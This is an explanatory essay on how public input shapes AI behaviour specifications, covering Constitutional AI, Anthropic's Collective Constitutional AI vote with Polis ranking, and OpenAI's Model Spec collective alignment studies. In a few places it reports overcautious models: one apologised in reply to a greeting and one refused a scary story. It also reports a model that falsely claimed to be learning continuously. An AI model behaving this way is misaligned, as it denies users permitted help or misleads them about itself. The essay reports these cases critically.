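# Public input into AI behaviour specifications, and what survey responses can justify

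## Behaviour specifications and the steps of a public input process

A behaviour specification is a document in which the developer of an AI model states how the model should behave, including what it should refuse to do, whose instructions it should follow when two people give conflicting ones, and how it should answer someone who asks about a symptom or argues about politics. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has the Model Spec. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and in September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. Employees of these companies write the documents, and the people who talk to the models mostly have no part in the writing. Since 2023, several developers have experimented with asking them for input. A public input process is any organised way of asking people outside the developer what a specification should say.

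How much their answers can change depends first on how a written rule gets into a model at all.

### From a written rule to a trained model

A language model begins as a system that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, and by 2022 the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compare pairs of answers. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict which answer the workers would pick, and the developer then adjusts the assistant until the preference model scores its answers highly. No one has to write down what the workers are rewarding. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) objected that the method typically takes tens of thousands of labels from workers, whose combined meaning nobody can feasibly summarise. They put part of the instruction into a short list of written principles,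 which they called a constitution.

Their method has two stages. The first starts with a model that is helpful but has had no training against harm, and with prompts written to draw harmful answers from it. In the worked example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app. The model then follows a pre-written instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and writes a critique saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Following another instruction, it rewrites the answer in light of the critique and advises against the idea. The cycle can be repeated on the revised answer, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They then trained a fresh model on the revised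 answers, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in.

In the next stage, a model replaces the paid workers in judging harm. The newly trained model produces two answers to a prompt. A separate "feedback model" reads both, together with one principle from a further set of 16, and picks the better answer. One of these principles asks for the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback model gives to the two answers become the label, so the label records how close the choice was. A preference model learns from 182,831 of these harm labels and from 135,296 comparisons in which human workers judged helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

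Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. Part of that gap may come from a change in the workers' instructions. For these comparisons, they were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered the scores of the older, more evasive models.

A principle's effect on a model depends partly on how often it is drawn and how it is worded. Each principle has a one in 16 chance of being drawn at every revision, so over four revisions a given principle is applied to only about 23 per cent of prompts (1 − (15/16)⁴). Bai and colleagues add that many of their 16 principles were quite similar. If the drafter, the person who turns responses into the text of a specification, writes three versions of the same idea, that idea gets roughly three times the weight,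 even if nobody intended it. When training ran too long, models became harsh or padded their answers with stock reassurance, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help. The number of principles had no significant effect on the overall harmlessness score, but that score would not show whether a model had learned any particular principle.

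### How developers use the documents of 2026

According to the blog post *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude's first published constitution, from 2023, had about 2,700 words, and its January 2026 successor has about 23,000. The new text is mostly argument. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they generally prefer cultivating judgment to imposing rules, and they give "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule they would not want. They worry that a model that learns to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. They do keep a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where an error would be so harmful that they don't want to rely on judgment.

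According to Anthropic's accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this text to construct conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. This clearly resembles the 2022 method, but outsiders know less about the details. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticise Anthropic for giving little context on how the constitution enters training. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* calls for at least the kind of overview that the company gave in 2023, for the good reason that the vaguer the text, the more its meaning depends on the training process.

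OpenAI treats its Model Spec as a target for model behaviour and says little in it about training methods. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI planned to give the first draft as guidelines to the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback, and to explore how far models could learn directly from the text. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an interface that different training techniques serve, usually written up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Some of its rules are fixed, but others are defaults that a user or business customer can override, so disagreements about the defaults matter less. OpenAI also publishes test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, so a sentence in the Spec can affect a model through a failed test as well as through training data.

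Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code, but it has started work on the tests. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a first set of 15 behaviours, from transparency to support for human autonomy, which the company breaks down into attributes that an evaluator can score.

None of these routes guarantees that the model will behave as specified. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, conceded at a Harvard panel that Claude does not follow its constitution 100 per cent of the time.

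### Who writes them

Claude's constitution has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. The title page also names Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models". According to the Harvard Gazette, Anthropic invited comments from more than a dozen outside experts, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain said Anthropic has been open that the document is not a constitution in the law-school sense, one that flows from the governed.

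The Model Spec has no comparable byline. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on it or propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from research, product, legal, policy and other departments approves the final version. OpenAI describes much of the work as translating existing internal policy into a simpler, more consistent form. It also reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely enough. This consensus is among colleagues who share an employer and much of their background.

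Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) was written by the unit that builds the company's language models, and it is 15,000 words long according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. Before releasing the draft, the unit consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to hold a six-week public consultation from mid-September, revise the text later in the year, and use it in model development from 2027. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that Microsoft intends to publish what it learned from the comments.

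### A short history of asking the public

When Bai and colleagues introduced the method, they acknowledged in a footnote that they had chosen their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

In May 2023 OpenAI made the first large attempt to find out how to gather public input on AI behaviour, offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly a thousand teams applied. The winners' prototypes included video discussions with an AI moderator, online dialogues that ended in votes on policy statements, and software that condenses many opinions into a few representative ones. OpenAI summarised the teams' experience in January 2024. Several teams had found that participants' views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Recruiting people with poor internet access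 or little English was hard. In one project a small group strongly opposed limits on what an assistant may answer, and majority voting overrode them. Teams also had to choose between producing a single agreed position and showing the range of positions people held. This was the funder's own summary of pilot projects, so it is better evidence about which problems arise than about how large they are. OpenAI then set up a team for what it calls collective alignment.

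Later efforts tied public input more closely to an actual document. In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on a constitution built from public votes. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first Model Spec and gave the public two weeks to comment. OpenAI singled out one default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which would have had the model stop arguing with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed people about sample answers. It said in 2026 that it had made many changes since the first version because of public feedback, which it received through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs, but it described those changes only in aggregate.

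Microsoft asks for more technical help in its consultation. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes questions that include how to be more concrete about "human flourishing", where the language is too loose to evaluate, and what happens when several AI systems interact. Specialists can answer these, but most other people would have more to say about what they want a model to do when they are upset.

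### The steps, and the choice at each

All these efforts involve the same eight steps, though an organiser may take some of them without noticing. The table illustrates the steps with the rule about professional help.

| Step | What someone has to choose | Possible choices for the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose views the process is about | All adults in a country; current users; people who have sought help for distress |
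| Question | What people see and what the options are | The text of the rule; a vignette, meaning a short described case, about a lonely user; two sample answers |
| Sample | How members of the population get in | Random selection; a paid online panel; an open invitation |
| Response | The form of the answer and the conditions for giving it | A vote, a rating, a ranking or a comment; alone or after discussion |
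| Aggregation | The rule that combines many responses into one result | A majority; an average; a requirement that every major group agree |
| Drafting | Who turns the result into text, and how closely | "Always recommend" or "recommend as appropriate" |
| Adoption | Who may accept, amend or reject the text | A company committee; an outside body |
| Training | How the text changes the model, and who checks | A principle for ranking answers; synthetic conversations; a scored test |

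The question, its options, the information people receive and the setting make up the elicitation. Two organisers who elicit views on the same rule in different ways may well get different answers. The aggregation method then determines how much of the heterogeneity, the differences between people or groups, remains in the result. If two thirds of respondents want the recommendation and one third find it insulting, the result under majority rule favours the recommendation and doesn't show that a third found it insulting.

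Drafting deserves more attention than it gets, because the same survey responses can support different wordings. The 2024 Model Spec told the assistant to recommend a professional "as appropriate" on sensitive topics such as medicine. A drafter could read the same responses as support for that wording or for "always", and the two would produce different models. Training can also have side effects that the responses don't address. Askell and colleagues fear that a model trained on the rule may learn to protect itself. That is a prediction about how neural networks generalise, and a person who endorses the rule in a survey has expressed no view on it. In the OpenAI and Microsoft consultations, members of the public supply responses, while the company controls drafting, adoption and training.

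Surveys, consultations and deliberations differ mainly in how participants are selected and how they respond. In a survey, the organiser recruits people and asks them all the same questions, usually in private, so that it can count the answers and, with a suitable sample, estimate what a wider population thinks. In a consultation, the organiser publishes a text or a set of questions and invites anyone to comment. Participants select themselves and contribute objections and suggestions, which the organiser can't sensibly convert into percentages of the public. OpenAI's two-week process in 2024 and Microsoft's six-week process in 2026 were both consultations. In a deliberation, participants receive information and discuss the matter with each other before giving a final response. A focus group also involves discussion, but the organiser normally uses it to hear views and concerns, and it can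 end without the group answering any question.

### Three conclusions from one result

Suppose a well-conducted survey shows that 70 per cent of adults in some country agree with the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A developer might draw any of three conclusions.

- The preference claim is that a given population wants a given behaviour. Here: adults in this country want AI models to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional.
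- The moral claim is that a given behaviour is right. Here: a model ought to make the recommendation every time, and one that only listens to a grieving user has done something wrong.
- The authority claim is that the developer is entitled to adopt a rule because it asked people. Here: the company may build the rule into its model, for the 30 per cent who objected as well, because it put the question and most respondents agreed.

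Each of these can be true while the others are false. The 70 per cent might want the recommendation but be mistaken about what helps people in distress. The recommendation might be right even though most people find it irritating. A fair procedure might entitle a developer to adopt a mediocre rule, just as a parliament can be entitled to pass a poor law. A wise and popular rule might come from a company that nobody authorised to make it.

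Developers' statements do not always distinguish between using public answers as evidence about what is right and using them to decide what to do while people still disagree. OpenAI argues that it needs a written specification partly because models often work in areas with no single moral answer on which everyone can agree. That is a reason to ask people, but it is compatible with both uses of their answers.

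## Voting on proposed rules: Collective Constitutional AI

A developer can find out what people want in a specification by letting them propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into technology. About 1,000 Americans took part, the organisers turned the votes into a constitution of 75 principles, and Anthropic trained a model on it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, who describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. They published the votes and a table of their edits, so outsiders can trace individual sentences from the participants to the training text.

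### Recruitment, seed statements and moderation

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. The organisers could not match on race because they relied on the company's demographic tools.

Two screening questions narrowed the sample further. One asked which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and the other asked which news they had read in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI both times could take part. In pilots without this screen, the organisers received a lot of spam and off-topic text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about and discussed generative AI. The votes are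 therefore better evidence about Americans who were already following AI than about American adults in general.

Participants read statements one at a time and chose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They could add statements of their own after 30 votes, a rule that cut down on duplicates and nonsense. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people makes 38. (There were 34 votes per statement, so they may have divided by the wrong number.)

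The organisers wrote 21 "seed statements" to start the process, because pilot participants who saw no examples had been unsure what to propose. They modelled seven on Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were deliberately contentious, such as the proposal that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand, which left 275. It also removed requests that it thought a constitution could not fulfil, including "The AI should report illegal activity". That was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write answers, but people might well disagree about this rule, and it was removed before the ranking.

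### How Polis ranks statements

The voting took place on Polis, an open-source platform that had earlier informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-sharing. Its software looks for groups of people who vote alike and ranks highest the statements that every group tends to accept.

1. The software puts the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement.
2. Most cells are empty, because each person votes on only a fraction of the statements, so the software fills the gaps with estimates.
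3. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the two directions along which participants differ most. Each person becomes a point on a plane, near others with similar votes.
4. A clustering method, k-means, sorts the points into groups so that each lies close to the centre of its own group. In this experiment it produced two groups.
5. For each statement, the software estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies these probabilities. The product is the statement's group-aware consensus.

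The estimate for one group is (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the added numbers give a statement with no votes an estimate of one half and prevent division by zero.

Suppose there is a group of 100 people and a group of 40, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 40 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
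|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90 | 20 | 110 of 140, or 79% | 91/102 × 21/42 = 0.45 |
| Statement B | 70 | 28 | 98 of 140, or 70% | 71/102 × 29/42 = 0.48 |

A receives 12 more votes than B, but Polis ranks B higher because B has about 70 per cent support in both groups, while half of the smaller group does not accept A. Polis's designers intend this result because they want to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". A single small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low, so the group of 40 has, in effect, as much influence on the score as the group of 100.

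The result therefore depends heavily on who ends up in which group, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division of the participants, which may miss other important divides. They would let each statement in turn divide people into those who accept it and those who don't, and average over all these divisions. They also found that the product can be higher for a statement that most of the larger group does not support than for one with the same total approval spread evenly. For example, suppose 100 voters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 approve a statement. If 60 per cent of each group approves, the product is 0.36 (leaving out the added numbers). If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, it is 0.43.

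### From the ranking to 75 principles

Across the 275 statements, group-aware consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index, which is one minus the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing, so it runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, meaning a gap of 75 percentage points on the typical statement. They conclude that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. I would limit this conclusion to statements as general as these, because hardly anyone votes against an AI being kind or truthful, and Huang and colleagues note that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it.

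Collective Constitutional AI had no natural point at which to cut off its ranked list of public statements. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took public statements from the top of the list until they had 95 ideas there as well, because their training method was known to work with a text of that length and density. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, which with two groups means about 85 per cent agreement in each. Had Polis found three groups, a statement with 85 per cent support in each would have scored 0.61 and been excluded. The agreement a statement needed therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution and the number of groups.

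Some of the rejected statements were simply unpopular, including the proposals that AI should have emotion and that it should be an ordained minister. Others divided the two groups. Huang and colleagues give two opposing examples, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, and both were rejected. Excluding such statements spares each group a rule it dislikes, but it leaves the constitution without guidance on a question the model will still have to answer. Huang and colleagues say that they did not address trade-offs between conflicting principles and left these to the model.

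The organisers then edited the remaining statements. Three people independently merged similar ones and settled their differences by consensus. The team also had to reword the statements as instructions for comparing two answers, so nearly every principle begins "Choose the response that". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives the final text of all 75 principles. The table shows a few beside the statements they came from.

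| What participants proposed | What the principle asks for |
|---|---|
| "AI should be easily understandable"; "The ai should give clear and concise answers" | The response that is "most easily understandable, and that gives clear and concise answers" |
| "Never sexually harass" | The response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |
| "AI should never control humans"; "AI should not rule human"; a similar statement about the ambition to lead | The response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
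| A statement asking for "concern for all", no injected opinions and only facts; another asking for proven facts without bias | The response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" |

The principle about clear answers merges its source statements faithfully. The one about harassment has changed from a ban on conduct to a comparison of how users might see two answers. "Never control humans" has become a matter of degree, which is hard to avoid when training consists of choosing the better of two responses. "Concern for all" was dropped. The editors tried to change as little as possible, and I see no sign that they pushed the text towards their own views. But the process gave participants no chance to see the finished principles and object.

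Merging also changes how much an idea counts, because repetition adds weight. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four. Huang and colleagues did not want an idea to gain weight because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, the organisers concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they are not sure they chose correctly. They also did not weight principles by importance, so a request for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" counts as much as a request for the most truthful one.

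### How much the two constitutions overlap

Anthropic reports that the public principles and its own 58 share roughly half their concepts. The public principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of them encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often discourage bad behaviour. They also omit some of the company's concerns, such as keeping answers unobjectionable for children and avoiding an impression of medical authority. The organisers had offered participants a seed statement against posing as a source of official medical or legal advice, but it isn't among the 75 public principles, presumably because it scored too low.

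The seed statements make the overlap less informative than it looks. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Yet at least nine of the 75 principles contain a seed statement, either alone or merged with participants' own, and the organisers had modelled five of those nine on Anthropic's constitution. The public principle Anthropic uses to illustrate the overlap, about respecting the human rights to freedom, universal equality and fair treatment, is almost word for word one of those five seeds.

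Participants' votes for these statements are evidence that they agreed with them, but not that the public independently arrived at what Anthropic had already written. The same caution applies to the differences. Huang and colleagues' example of a distinctively public principle, the rule against giving information without high confidence in it, also started as a seed statement.

### What the public text changed in the model

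Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its small model at the time. It trained one with the public constitution and the other, the "Standard" model, with its own constitution. Everything else was identical, including the random seeds.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
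| Helpfulness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Public input evidently did not damage the model's abilities. For the harmlessness ratings, paid workers chatted with two models at once and picked the better response, 500 times for each pair of models. The model trained on Anthropic's text had a small lead of 22 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. Anthropic's memo for policymakers, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), describes the two models as equally helpful and harmless.

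The main result in favour of the public text comes from BBQ, a test of social bias that asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. The Public model scored as less biased on all nine dimensions, with large improvements on disability and physical appearance. The public text's emphasis on accessibility may explain the gain on disability. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". Each constitution had only one training run, so it's hard to tell how much of this difference another run would reproduce.

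Training on the public's principles did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans, the Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to principles about impartiality, which led the model to decline more questions. I don't think this counts against the experiment, because people who have political opinions can still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

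None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure this. Instead, they compared individual answers to prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, and the Standard model said it had no view. The Public model did worse in other examples. One principle in the public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to write a scary story about death, although people who wanted AI not to be scary were probably not thinking of fiction. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model falsely claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter, even though several other principles require truthfulness.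 These answers were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such problems occur, but they do show how a principle can go wrong when nobody has tested it on cases before the vote.

Training choices also affected the outcome. Both models were trained on the same database of prompts, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake" because it may have had no prompts relevant to some of the public principles. A principle about disability, for example, can have little effect if few prompts are relevant to it. Early versions of both models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful responses. The team corrected this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data, which changed the models a great deal even though the votes did not cover it.

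### What reached a released Claude model

*The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's description of the models it announced in March 2024, reports that Claude's constitution gained a principle asking Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic credits the public input process for the principle and says that adding it lowered stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023.

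This principle began as three statements about disability, which the editors merged into one. The merged statement went into the public constitution, and Anthropic then chose it for its products. Anthropic made no comparable announcement about the public's stronger emphasis on objectivity, which Huang and colleagues describe as one of the greatest differences between the texts. Participants influenced the released models through a proposal that the company was free to accept or ignore. The 2026 constitution has since replaced the list that contained the principle, and Anthropic now treats that constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

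The organisers differed in how much they claimed for the experiment. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls it a success and says that the process excited CIP's members more than the model did. Anthropic told policymakers in a memo that the method increases representation and accountability. Huang and colleagues are more careful, and say they want to avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the US public. I think the memo's claim about accountability goes too far, since participants had no way to hold Anthropic to anything.

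### Later projects

The Collective Intelligence Project later sought opinions beyond the United States through Global Dialogues, a recurring series in which it asks people in many countries about their hopes and fears for AI. The series reaches a wider population, but the project uses it to collect attitudes to AI in general, not to draft a constitution for a particular model.

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue that a vote on a rule mixes up what people want with what they predict the rule will do. In their example, Alice judges a model's answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive but, without medical training, may prefer an answer that makes survival less likely. Two people with the same aim may also vote differently on a rule because they expect it to have different effects. Konya and colleagues therefore let the public choose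 objectives and asked experts to find rules that would achieve them.

They tried this on three kinds of mental health conversation, from general information to high-risk cases. About 300 Americans discussed the subject on Remesh, an online platform, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements with broad support. Seven mental health experts revised the draft in a two-hour workshop. Another 300 or so members of the public then voted. An objective passed if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the least favourable segment of the population. The segments were based on characteristics such as age, religion, party and use of AI, whereas Polis forms its groups from the votes. Taking the lowest segment also differs from multiplying, though it would still favour B in the example of statements A and B, by 70 per cent to 50.

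The final sets of objectives had 96 to 98 per cent support, and at least 92 per cent in every segment. An earlier process, in which people voted on a policy for such conversations, reached only 76 per cent. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions removed much of the disagreement. They may be right, but support may also have been higher because objectives are vaguer than policies and because the process had already discarded objectives that fell short of the thresholds.

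The experts next wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. For each rule and objective, Konya and colleagues subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hurt the objective from the share who thought it would help. A rule's weight is the average of these differences over all objectives. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 and averaged 0.35. GPT-4o then graded how well an answer followed each applicable rule, from −1 to 1, and the weighted average of the grades became the answer's score. On 65 test answers, the scores correlated at 0.841 with experts' judgements of whether the answers served the objectives. Konya and colleagues propose using such scores for training and for safety checks before release, but did not train a model with them.

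Under this scheme, the public would vote on aims, such as keeping people safe or respecting their choices, and experts would judge whether a rule like "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" serves them. This is an improvement where people disagree about what helps. It does less where the aims conflict, for example if constant referrals prevent a few disasters but make many users feel dismissed. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Konya and colleagues ranked the objectives by public preference, but their formula gives every objective the same weight, so the ranking has no effect on the score. They acknowledge that their process looks for shared aims, and leave conflicting ones to future work.

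## Ranking sample answers: OpenAI's collective alignment studies

Participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them. In 2025 OpenAI instead showed people sample answers, asked which they preferred and why, and used their choices to work out changes to the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the Spec and that OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. But OpenAI never showed participants the Spec in the study, so it had to infer their agreement.

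### What participants ranked

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI generated the prompts artificially, on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a model. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same study, gives examples. One user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how he can legally avoid hiring them. A parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay.

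For each prompt, participants ranked four AI-written answers and gave their reasons. OpenAI says three of the answers covered different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues instead say the four were picked at random from a set written from different viewpoints. Participants then rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

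### What 80 per cent agreement means

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI needed a ranking of the same answers under the Spec. The search for new rules required hundreds of thousands of such rankings, too many for employees who know the Spec's intended meaning to produce. OpenAI therefore built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that receives the Spec and ranks the four answers by it. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average.

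OpenAI does not explain how it calculated this figure, and the level that chance would produce depends on what counts as agreement.

| What counts as agreement | Agreement if the ranker guesses |
|---|---|
| The same order for a pair of answers | 50% |
| The same favourite among the four | 25% |
| The same order for all four | about 4% (1 in 24) |

The 80 per cent figure most likely refers to pairs of answers, because Hitzig and colleagues count pairs in their own work on the data. Four answers make six pairs, so a participant and the ranker would, on average, order almost five of the six the same way.

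That is well above chance, but it may be easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose one of the four answers is so bad that everyone, including the ranker, puts it last. That settles three of the six pairs. If the ranker guessed the order of the other three answers, it would get half of the remaining pairs right on average, bringing total agreement to 75 per cent. Readers therefore cannot infer much about agreement on the harder choices without knowing how many of the answers were obviously poor.

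The 80 per cent figure also depends on the model that does the ranking, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence from the Spec, that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply differently. One ranker might favour the one-sided essay that a user asked for, while another might favour an essay that ends with a paragraph of objections. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, and it thinks this probably influences how the ranker interprets the Spec. Some of the 80 per cent may therefore come from what the ranker had learned about people's tastes in general. OpenAI could have tested this by having the same model rank the answers without any Spec, but it reports no such test.

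OpenAI recommends that future research try different base models. *SpecEval* (2025), an evaluation of how well models follow their developers' specifications, already includes results with different models as the judge.

Agreement varied by subject. GPT-5 Thinking graded how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, and OpenAI calculated agreement for each section from the conversations graded most relevant to it. Participants and the ranker agreed most on honesty and humility, fairness, and objectivity. They disagreed more about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These differences are more informative than the overall average because OpenAI can use them to find parts of the text that may need fixing. They still depend on one model, which both sorted the conversations and ranked the answers.

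### From rankings to proposed text

OpenAI concentrated on the largest gaps between participants and the ranker, and tried two ways of turning them into proposals. One was an automated loop:

1. A reasoning model reads conversations in which participants and the ranker disagreed, along with the participants' reasons, and looks for patterns.
2. It proposes a change to the Spec.
3. The Model Spec Ranker ranks the answers again under the changed text.
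4. The loop selects proposals that bring the ranker closer to the participants.

OpenAI ran this with large batches of conversations, which can reveal broad patterns, and with one conversation at a time, which lets the model spend more reasoning on subtle points. The proposals from the two approaches overlapped substantially.

Step 3 is an advantage over the Anthropic experiment, which had no such test. But the test shows only that a sentence changes this ranker's behaviour on these prompts. A different model might interpret the same sentence differently, as OpenAI acknowledges, and people might reject the sentence if they read it.

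In the other loop, a researcher reviewed the preferences as a whole and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to the intent behind each change. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated loop missed. But one person can't read everything as the number of participants grows. The method also gives the drafter a lot of discretion, and the model checks the intent of each change but not its wording. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether reasons given about single conversations support a general rule is "not an exact science".

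OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not measure, such as large-scale manipulation or a model's failure to recognise what a user intends. The research team revised the proposals by hand during these discussions. OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where the Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted but its wording was unclear. It also said it would be less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority.

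### Which proposals reached the Spec

Two summaries of OpenAI's announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same outcomes for three proposals. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, from a company that sells AI services, also includes wording from before and after the change on political content. The last column of the table compares these outcomes with the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

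| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Grounds | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarifies the existing rule | Includes the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale | Still prohibits it |
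| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended this, but wanted more research and product work first | Still prohibits it outside scientific, artistic and similar contexts |

The change OpenAI adopted is modest. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text keeps that condition and adds that the subject makes no difference. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a persuasive speech for "Candidate X", and the model should write it. Someone who had been refused such a speech would notice the difference, but OpenAI did not have to give up any principle.

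The ban on tailored persuasion remains one of the Spec's fixed rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, but should offer relevant information and the general case for the other candidate. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise get targeted material by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

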